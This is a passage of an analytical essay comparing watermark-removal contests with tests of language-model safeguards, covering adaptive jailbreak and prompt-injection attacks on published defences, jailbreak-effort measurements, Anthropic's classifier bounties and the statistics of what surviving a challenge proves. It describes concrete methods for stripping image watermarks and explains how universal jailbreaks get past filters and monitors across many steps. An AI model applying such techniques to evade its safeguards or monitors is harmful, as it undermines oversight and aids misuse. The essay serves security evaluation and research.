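For images, the closest successor to the SDMI and BOWS challenges was a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to its website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), entrants competed for a share of $7,000 from 16 September to 7 November as they tried to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. To qualify for a prize, leading teams had to give the organisers their methods and code. Human judges chose the winners, to stop teams from winning by gaming the automatic quality scores.

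The competition had two tracks of 300 images each. In the "beige-box" track, entrants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, while in the black-box track they knew neither. They could check their results up to five times a day in each track, or about 265 times over the whole period.

The competition drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues) reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the mark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping visual quality high. The winning attacks, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), removed 95.7% of marks in the black-box track and 96.3% in the beige-box track, with detectors set to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand.

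Half the beige-box images carried a version of StegaStamp, a neural watermark. The team generated 1,000 images and made two watermarked copies of each, one carrying a random 100-bit message and the other carrying the same message with every bit reversed. They trained an autoencoder to turn the first copy into the second. Because the copies differed only in their watermarks, the autoencoder learned to alter the watermark without changing the picture. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

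The rebuilt pictures had faded colours and weaker contrast, so the team adjusted them to match the marked originals. This raised the share of marks that the detector still found from 2.3% to 3.7%, but the overall score improved because the picture quality was better.

The other half carried a version of Tree-Ring, which marks the random numbers an image generator starts from. The team moved each picture sideways by seven pixels and filled the gap at the edge with the original columns. This required no training. As with SDMI's technology F, shifting the content slightly was enough to defeat the watermark.

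In the black-box track, the team sorted the images into four groups by the traces they found of the unknown watermarks: odd borders, circles in a plot of the image's frequencies, squares in that plot, or nothing. The team then used an image generator to partly redraw each image, with settings suited to its group and a caption from ChatGPT to keep the content the same.

Secrecy made little difference to the winners, who left 4.3% of watermarks detectable when they didn't know the watermarking methods and 3.7% when they did. The comparison is rough because the images and watermarks in the two tracks may not have been equally hard to attack.

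The quality standard mattered more. Shamshad and colleagues report that the StegaStamp attack ended with a PSNR of 28.1 dB, which would have failed the 30 dB limit in the first BOWS contest. Erasing the Invisible combined PSNR with several measures closer to human perception, which let the winners make larger changes than the BOWS entrants could. A person comparing the pictures in the paper would still struggle to find the damage.

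### An old watermark against two new ones

Gesny and Giboulot's comparison of Broken Arrows with the neural watermarks Videoseal and TrustMark covered four levels of access to the detector.

Broken Arrows was by far the hardest to remove with full access, and it also did better when the attacker could only get yes-or-no answers from the detector. After 2,000 queries per image, the changes that defeated it in every case were more than five times larger in amplitude than those that defeated the neural marks. Gesny and Giboulot attribute this to blind spots in the neural detectors. A network learns from a limited set of pictures and can behave erratically on pictures slightly unlike any of them, so there is often a gap in the detection region close to a marked picture. Broken Arrows' detector follows a geometric rule and doesn't have such gaps.

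At the third level, the attacker had no detector but could use a substitute, such as a network that judges whether a picture looks altered. The result depended on how much damage the attacker would accept. Broken Arrows was the most secure when the attack kept the PSNR above 35 dB, but Videoseal was better below that. Shrinking a picture and rebuilding it with an autoencoder removes the medium-fine detail where Broken Arrows puts much of its mark.

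Videoseal also did slightly better than the others at the fourth level, where the attacker had no feedback. This level most resembles ordinary processing, which designers train neural marks to survive. TrustMark did worst, because very strong JPEG compression removed it. Redrawing the picture with an image generator worked equally well against all three marks.

The comparison gives Broken Arrows some advantages. Its mark carries no message, whereas Videoseal can carry 256 bits and TrustMark 100. The test also left out geometric changes that designers usually train neural watermarks to survive.

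### Marks in everyday use

Most of these watermarks are research projects, but companies have deployed some similar ones. Resemble AI's speech generator Chatterbox adds a neural watermark called Perth to its output by default. Zhong and colleagues found that Perth's detector still detected the watermark in 86.5% of clips after faint noise was added, and in all of them after processing by a vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from its spectrum. Adding noise and then using a program to regenerate the speech reduced the detection rate to 4% or less. All of these programs are publicly available.

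Google's SynthID for images adds its mark after the picture is complete, as Videoseal and TrustMark do. According to Gesny and Giboulot, it processes a picture in patches, which helps the mark survive cropping and similar changes. This addresses lost alignment but does not by itself protect against an attacker who redraws the whole picture.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Article 50 requires the marking to be as robust as is technically feasible, taking account of its cost and the state of the art. It does not define "robust", which could mean surviving ordinary processing or surviving deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A mark like Perth could pass under the first reading and fail under the second.

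## Does the same gap appear in safeguards on language models?

Language-model safeguards show the same gap. In studies published since October 2025, defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them, and some failed almost every time. Developers have made a few commercial models much harder to break, but expert testers still manage to break them.

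### Ordinary use and old attacks

Most people who use a language model aren't trying to get past its safeguards. A nurse asks what dose of a drug is dangerous, or a novelist asks how a poison works. Occasionally someone makes a harmful request without much thought and accepts the refusal. Developers check that a model handles such requests sensibly. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report that accompanies the model, gives results for biology requests. The largest version, Sol, avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3%.

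Many developers and researchers also test models on fixed lists of old jailbreaks. Attackers wrote these prompts for earlier models, and the developer may have trained the new model on the same list or a similar one. The test is static because the prompts don't change in response to the defence, and the resulting failure rate is an average over the prompts on the list.

An attacker can revise each attempt in the light of the last reply. Let r be a harmful request, p a prompt, and S(p, r) = 1 if the model's reply to p gives useful help with r. The worst-case failure rate is then

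F_worst = Pr[ S(p, r) = 1 for at least one prompt p ]

where the probability is over harmful requests. The watermark version of this formula had a quality budget, but here the attacker can write anything at all, as long as the answer is useful.

Finding a new prompt for every request is slow, so attackers prefer a universal jailbreak, a single strategy s that turns any request r into a prompt s(r). Its success rate is

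A(s) = Pr[ S(s(r), r) = 1 ]

SDMI's judges asked a similar question when they checked whether an attack on one song also worked on others.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. They found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Other researchers published defences that passed their own tests, but attackers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known methods. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described one reason in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Attack programs usually calculate which small changes to the pixels would mislead the classifier most, and some defences only made that calculation harder. The misleading pictures still existed, and an attacker who adapted the program could find them.

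Carlini is also a lead author of *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the October 2025 re-evaluation of language-model defences. It argues that people who test these defences have forgotten the earlier lesson. Many reuse a fixed set of old attacks, while others run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The paper also notes that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks had failed. Training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks at every step, and then only against the kind of attack searched for, a weakness that neural watermarks share.

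### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences, which they chose to cover a wide range of techniques. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an e-mail or a web page. The team followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates below can't be used to rank the defences.

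| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | 95% for one; for the other, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

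Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences that add instructions let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a benchmark, and one of the trained models let through 2%.

For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to work, usually a program that proposed a prompt, received a score and tried again. One such program made 32 series of five attempts on each case and learned from the results. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, so they did not try to keep costs down, and their results don't show how cheaply it could be broken. They also gave the attacking program the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service would probably not show its users. The attack success rates are therefore better evidence that these defences have weaknesses than of how often a real attacker would succeed.

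People did even better than automated search. The team held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them were trying, but a popular commercial model has far more users than the contest had participants.

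One of the hidden-information defences provides a small test of Kerckhoffs's principle. Attackers succeeded in 76% of cases when they knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when they knew its full design. As in the first BOWS contest, secrecy helped the defender less than one might expect when attackers could keep trying.

### The same defences under a weaker attack

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap. It compared seven existing defences against prompt injection, chosen to represent the same four types, with the team's new defence, RETA, on two small open models. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases. The adaptive attacks took too many resources to run on all of them, so the team used 40. Four of the six adaptive methods had a stated limit, which ranged from 80 to 260 queries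 to the defended model per case.

On one of the two models, Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each of the seven defences succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average, and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. On the other model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The three defences that had looked strongest on the fixed attacks reached up to 50.0% under adaptive attack:

| Defence (on Qwen3-4B) | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack | Adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues |
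|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.2% | 57.5% | – |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 71% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 76–95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 96% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | – |

The fixed and adaptive columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose the 40 cases after a simple attack had already worked on them when the model had no defence. The undefended model gives a rough idea of how much this selection matters. Its highest attack success rate rose by about 11 points between the two columns, whereas PIGuard's rose by 44. PIGuard cut the highest success rate by 88% when the attacks were fixed but by only 13% when they were adaptive. MetaSecAlign remained more effective, with cuts of 90% and 57%.

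The adaptive rates are probably too low. At least one old attack had succeeded in each of the 40 cases when the model had no defence, yet the best adaptive program succeeded in only 57.5% of them against the same undefended model. An attacker who tried the old attacks first should have done better. Nasr and colleagues also got much higher rates against the same defences, though with different target models and cases, and one of the programs in the later study copied its default settings from theirs. An adaptive tester, who revises every attempt, can therefore still be a weak attacker. Similarly, the first version of the random-walk attack on image watermarks was far less effective than a later one.

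RETA's low rates need similar caution. Its designers ran the attacks themselves, and 7.5% is only three of 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. They also trained a model on attacks generated by an adaptive program. The model became better at resisting attacks of that kind but worse at resisting one it hadn't seen, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The program had kept producing variations on two themes. RETA's training rewards the attacking program for finding different strategies, which is a sensible response to the problem of a fixed list.

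Neither study tested systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material. He and colleagues left them out because current benchmarks didn't allow a fair comparison. These systems are meant to limit what hidden instructions can do rather than recognise them, so the failures of filters and training are little evidence of how well they would work.

Two of the most capable models of mid-2026 showed the same pattern at lower rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. They stopped almost all the fixed methods of disguising a request, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

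### How much work does it take?

Testers rarely fail completely, so the effort they need is a more useful measure for a deployed model than whether they succeed. The best-known figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems in various ways, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

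The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one in the second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time filters like the ones Anthropic opened to a public challenge, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

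This is a real improvement, but it comes from two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the institute concluded that a developer's effort mattered most.

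In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the effort of an attack in dollars (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts on requests about five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber). They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests about at least one kind of threat.

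| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

(The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).)

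A static test was enough to expose serious weaknesses in Grok and Gemini, and those weaknesses matter even if attackers don't adapt. It is harder to interpret the results for models where the test found no universal attacks. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible attacks were universal, but that could still be as many as 300,000 of the 100 million possible attacks. Timm and colleagues also excluded every method that revises an attack in response to the target model, and they describe their standard as a minimum that cannot show a model to be secure.

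Two other accounts suggest they were right to be cautious. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (June 2026) reported that someone had got past Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks within days of its release. Anthropic may have fixed that weakness before the July test. According to a summary of part of the GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security company, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

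Developers report further progress since then. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also used new rounds of automated attacks and outside testers, but it does not say how many hours an expert needed. The effort needed to get past safeguards has therefore clearly risen for the best-protected models on the best-protected subjects. How much it has risen since 2025 is less clear, because the later results are given in dollars or refusal rates instead of expert hours.

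### Where a model is like a song, and where it isn't

Once a label has sold a watermarked song, it can't recall the copies. If somebody works out how to remove the mark, everyone can use the same program to do it. Open-weight models have much the same problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define the model, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The UK AI Security Institute reports that simple methods can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse, that users can switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

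The lesson from watermarks applies fully to language models that an attacker can modify. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because changing the model is easier than finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards. A test that only sends prompts to an unaltered copy therefore misses the most obvious attack.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, which gives the developer options that SDMI never had, starting with watching for attacks in progress. A pirate with an SDMI player could have tried altered files at home without anyone noticing, but someone who sends dozens or hundreds of suspicious prompts to a hosted model leaves a record. The developer can close the account or, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, make the model more cautious with users who look risky. Attackers can open more accounts or practise on another model first, much as BOWS entrants could have shared out their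 queries. Still, each attempt risks detection, which the academic tests leave out because their attacking programs could fail as often as the query budget allowed.

Developers can monitor hosted models and ban attackers, which weakens one conclusion from the watermark challenges. A high success rate with free and unlimited attempts doesn't necessarily mean that a hosted model is easy to misuse. But a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks doesn't show that monitoring works either, because it doesn't measure whether the developer would notice a new attack before it succeeded. A realistic test has to include the monitoring and the bans.

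The developer can also repair a hosted model. Penligent reports that OpenAI fixed the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that the UK institute had found before launch, but that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. This is a good use of a static test, but it can only confirm that known jailbreaks are still blocked.

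A break in a hosted model may last days or weeks before the provider patches it, while a break in SDMI's watermark would have lasted as long as people owned the discs. This difference weakens the lesson that one successful attack makes a safeguard worthless. But it doesn't change the gap between static and adaptive results, and a patch can't remove an answer that the attacker has already saved.

Attackers can also switch models, which limits what one developer's repairs can achieve. If Claude or GPT refuses a request, the person can try Grok or Gemini, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could do this. If a less protected model is capable enough for the purpose, the attacker's cost is closer to $58 than to $14,000.

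### Judging the answer

The organisers of BOWS could check automatically whether an attack had worked, because they measured picture quality by PSNR. Language has no agreed measure of this kind. A model may seem to comply with a dangerous request but give a vague or wrong answer, or begin with a refusal and then provide the important information.

Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, but that model can be wrong too. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking programs sometimes exploited the automatic grader instead of the defence, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. The UK AI Security Institute adds that even when a model actually complies with a harmful request, its compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

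The institute's comparison with a model that has no safeguards is the closest equivalent to PSNR. The tester puts the same questions to a jailbroken model and to a similarly capable one without safeguards, then compares the accuracy of their answers. If the jailbroken model does much worse, the attack has degraded the answers the attacker wanted. This comparison requires expert graders and questions with known answers, so it is slower than calculating a PSNR. The lack of an agreed measure changes how people must run the test and makes published success rates less certain, since they could be too high or too low. It gives no reason to expect that a defence that passed a static test will survive an adaptive one.

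A more serious difference is that a music pirate succeeds once the watermark is removed, whereas one forbidden answer from a language model is rarely enough to cause a disaster. Much of OpenAI's defence relies on attackers needing more than one answer. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems at many stages, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them. It expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

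A simple calculation shows both the strength of this argument and its weak point. The monitors on GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cyber examples in OpenAI's own evaluation set, and so missed 19.4%. Suppose that a project takes ten steps and that the monitors miss each one independently with that probability. The chance of missing all ten is

0.194¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000008

or about one in 13 million. With a universal jailbreak, however, the steps are no longer independent, because whatever fooled the monitors at the first step is likely to fool them at the next. In the extreme case, the chance of getting through all ten steps is the same as for one. OpenAI accordingly says that it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task. The jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 were of the dangerous kind. According to Penligent, they kept working through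 long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them.

The many steps between an answer and a disaster therefore weaken the lesson for jailbreaks that work only once or twice, but barely weaken it for universal ones. Those steps also make delay useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to find, which gives governments and others time to prepare. A safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful, provided its developer knows roughly how long it will hold against someone trying to break it.

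## What does a public challenge prove?

Developers often test how long a safeguard will withstand attack by offering a prize for breaking it. A successful attack shows that the safeguard has a flaw, but when nobody wins, the developer usually wants to tell customers that it is secure. Security researchers have long disputed whether the lack of a winner proves this.

### Schneier's objections

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that surviving a public challenge does not prove a system is secure, and gave three reasons why such contests seldom produce useful data.

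The rules of public challenges are usually unfair to the attacker. Most contests ignore Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping the method secret, and they define in advance what counts as a break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to decrypt it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

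The organiser also has no control over the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may do 1,000 hours of distinct work, or they may all repeat the same 100 hours. The organiser may not know whether any of them was competent.

Finally, the prizes are too small. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work. He thought that was too little time even to dig through the code. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect only $2,000 on average, or two days' pay. Skilled people do better on projects that pay for their time or let them publish.

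Schneier allowed a few exceptions. He considered the security company RSA's contests to factor large numbers fair and useful because researchers were already interested in factoring. He also approved of the competition to choose AES, a new encryption standard, and expected the analysis of its 15 candidates to take several years. His own team had entered a cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it. The design was public, and the rules did not specify what a winning criticism had to achieve.

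SDMI's contest had a secret design, a fixed definition of success and a $10,000 prize. Schneier (2001) applied his argument to it that January in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*. Even if SDMI was right that entrants had broken only two of its technologies, he saw no reason to trust the others. He also argued that one capable attacker is enough to defeat a watermark, because she can share the unmarked music or a tool for removing the mark.

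An attacker who succeeds may also keep quiet, because a break can be worth far more once the product is on sale. A reader made this objection on the cypherpunks mailing list in December 1998, in *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. Schneier's own essay already contained a version of it. He imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house, and a burglar who gets in but decides to come back when there is something more valuable to take. A music pirate had the same reason to wait in September 2000, since the labels had not yet released any music with the new marks.

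### Can a better contest measure security?

In 2007, Lie and Satyanarayanan, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, replied that these complaints were about the way vendors ran their contests. They proposed handing the job to an independent certifier, which would work as follows:

1. The vendor chooses a scenario (what the attacker must achieve and is allowed to do), a reward and a time period, and pays a fee smaller than the reward.
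2. The certifier's own experts examine the system. If they find a flaw, the process ends and the certifier keeps the fee.
3. If they find none, the certifier invites the public to attack.
4. If nobody succeeds in time, the certifier issues a certificate that states the scenario, the reward and the period, and expires after a few years.

Buyers could then compare products tested under the same scenario, and a larger reward or a longer period would indicate a stronger product. Lie and Satyanarayanan also argued that attackers have a reason not to keep a break secret, because unless they all collude, anyone who delays reporting it may lose the reward to somebody else.

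The scheme deals well with unfair rules because the vendor no longer judges the result. The audit also guarantees some skilled testing before the contest begins. If nobody claims the reward, that is good evidence that attackers with no better use for a break haven't found one, but weaker evidence about a pirate or a spy, who could earn more by waiting.

The reward and the period are weak measures because they describe what the organiser offered, which may be very different from the work attackers did. Lie and Satyanarayanan acknowledge that they don't know how either measure relates to strength. They doubt that a system that survives ten months is ten times as secure as one that survives one month, or that $1 million attracts ten times as many attackers as $100,000. The first BOWS watermark would have earned an accurate but misleading certificate after its first six weeks.

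### Anthropic's two challenges

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed results from challenges to a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. The first version was a pair of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One read the user's request, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

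In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a private bounty that Anthropic ran with HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants knew the system's general design. They had to find a single jailbreak that produced answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

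None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it against the hours participants reported.

The prototype they attacked was too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and tested it against many automatically generated jailbreak attempts. Fewer than 5% succeeded, and no single method got answers to all ten test questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the new filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

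Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a later public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels. Anthropic offered no prize at first, then on the third day announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

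| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | one week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | more than 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Filters | prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | apparently the improved version |
| Subject | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
| Questions | ten | eight |
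| Feedback | list of answers that passed, then usually one retry | automatic grading of attempts |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, and one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two teams combined several jailbreaks. If the challenge had lasted only five days, Anthropic could have reported that its filters had withstood the attacks.

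The success also weakened the evidence from the automated test. If the public challenge used the improved filters, people took less than a week to find the kind of jailbreak that thousands of generated prompts had failed to produce.

Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although on a commercial service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated them. These differences affect how dangerous the jailbreak was, but they do not cast doubt on the flaw it revealed.

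### What counts as a break?

On the day the public challenge opened, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post named after the paper, that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose the standard because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without scientific training can't tell when an answer is wrong. To illustrate, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting ten in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that treating the steps as independent is a simplification.

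Anthropic's reasoning supports treating universal jailbreaks as the most dangerous kind, but it doesn't show that an all-or-nothing score is a good measure. Such a score depends heavily on the hardest question. In the private bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. An organiser could change a system's result from "broken" to "survived" by adding one very hard question. Willison's objection therefore holds for what the bounty measured.

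The organisers also had to decide which part of the system they were testing. One report in the private bounty seemed to answer all ten questions. A programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer, and Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but an attacker could also have used the error, so the bounty did find a break in the service as a whole.

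### What 183 failures show

Suppose each participant has the same probability *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, and that nobody's success or failure affects anyone else's. The probability that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the bound is roughly

p ≈ 3/n

For 183 participants it is 3/183, or about 1.6%, so the private bounty is consistent with a system that 16 out of every thousand such people could break.

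A much lower rate would still be a problem. If one person in a thousand could break the system, there would be an 83% chance that all 183 participants would fail. But among a thousand attackers, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and one is enough if that person shares the method.

By the same arithmetic, the two challenges provide little evidence about which set of filters was stronger. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there is a 58% chance that a group of 183 people would find none. The prototype may well have been harder to break, since it refused so much, but the counts of universal jailbreaks don't establish that.

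These figures depend on who was counted. The public challenge's count of 339 participants equals the number who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out people who tried and failed. The private bounty's count had a threshold of 15 queries, which included people who had made little effort.

In practice, participants are neither similar nor independent. Sharma and colleagues recruited professors, experienced testers and motivated newcomers. Suppose only three of the 183 had the skill to find a universal jailbreak. The other 180 failures are then no evidence about skilled attackers, and the three experts' failures put an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next such expert succeeds. The bound of 1.6% applies to a person picked at random from the same mixed group, but a government laboratory or a criminal group would not choose its attackers that way.

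The participants' attempts aren't independent, because people read the same papers and start with the same well-known tricks. If the 183 participants tried only 20 distinct approaches, the effective sample size is closer to 20, and the bound rises to about 14%. This puts a number on Schneier's complaint about the ten people with 100 hours each. Both problems make survival weaker evidence than the simple formula suggests.

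### Later filters

Anthropic continued to run private bounties. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared four systems, the first of which protected the same model with the original two-filter design.

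They counted an attack as a "high-risk" flaw if it passed on more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. This partly answers Willison's objection, because an attack no longer has to work on every question to count.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per thousand attempts | Passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
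| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The result in the first row changes how we should interpret the 2024–25 bounty. Participants in that bounty found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, but later participants found four in a system of the same general design, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The later filters refused far less ordinary traffic, which may be why they were easier to break. The 183 participants in the first bounty spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each, so many of them probably stopped sooner than the later winners did.

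The third row is the clearest evidence in the paper against trusting a system because it survived a public challenge. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty found an attack that passed on all eight questions, even though Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The kind of certificate Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed would have listed a clean result and the highest reward for any system Anthropic had tested so far.

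The production system screens every chat with a probe, a check on the model's internal calculations that takes very little compute, and sends suspicious chats to a stronger filter. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute used, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

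The flaw rate fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, but the last rate is based on a single flaw. If the production system were no better than the original design, testers would find 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts. They would find one or none about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is greater. The new filters are probably better. Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining the probe with a filter stopped more recorded jailbreaks than either did alone. But the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that the filters improved, because the testers sent fewer attempts than in any of the three earlier rounds.

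### Challenges in 2026

SecurityWeek reported that before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty and found no universal jailbreak. By the same rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar work.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and classed the jailbreak as minor. It trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, and access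 resumed on 1 July.

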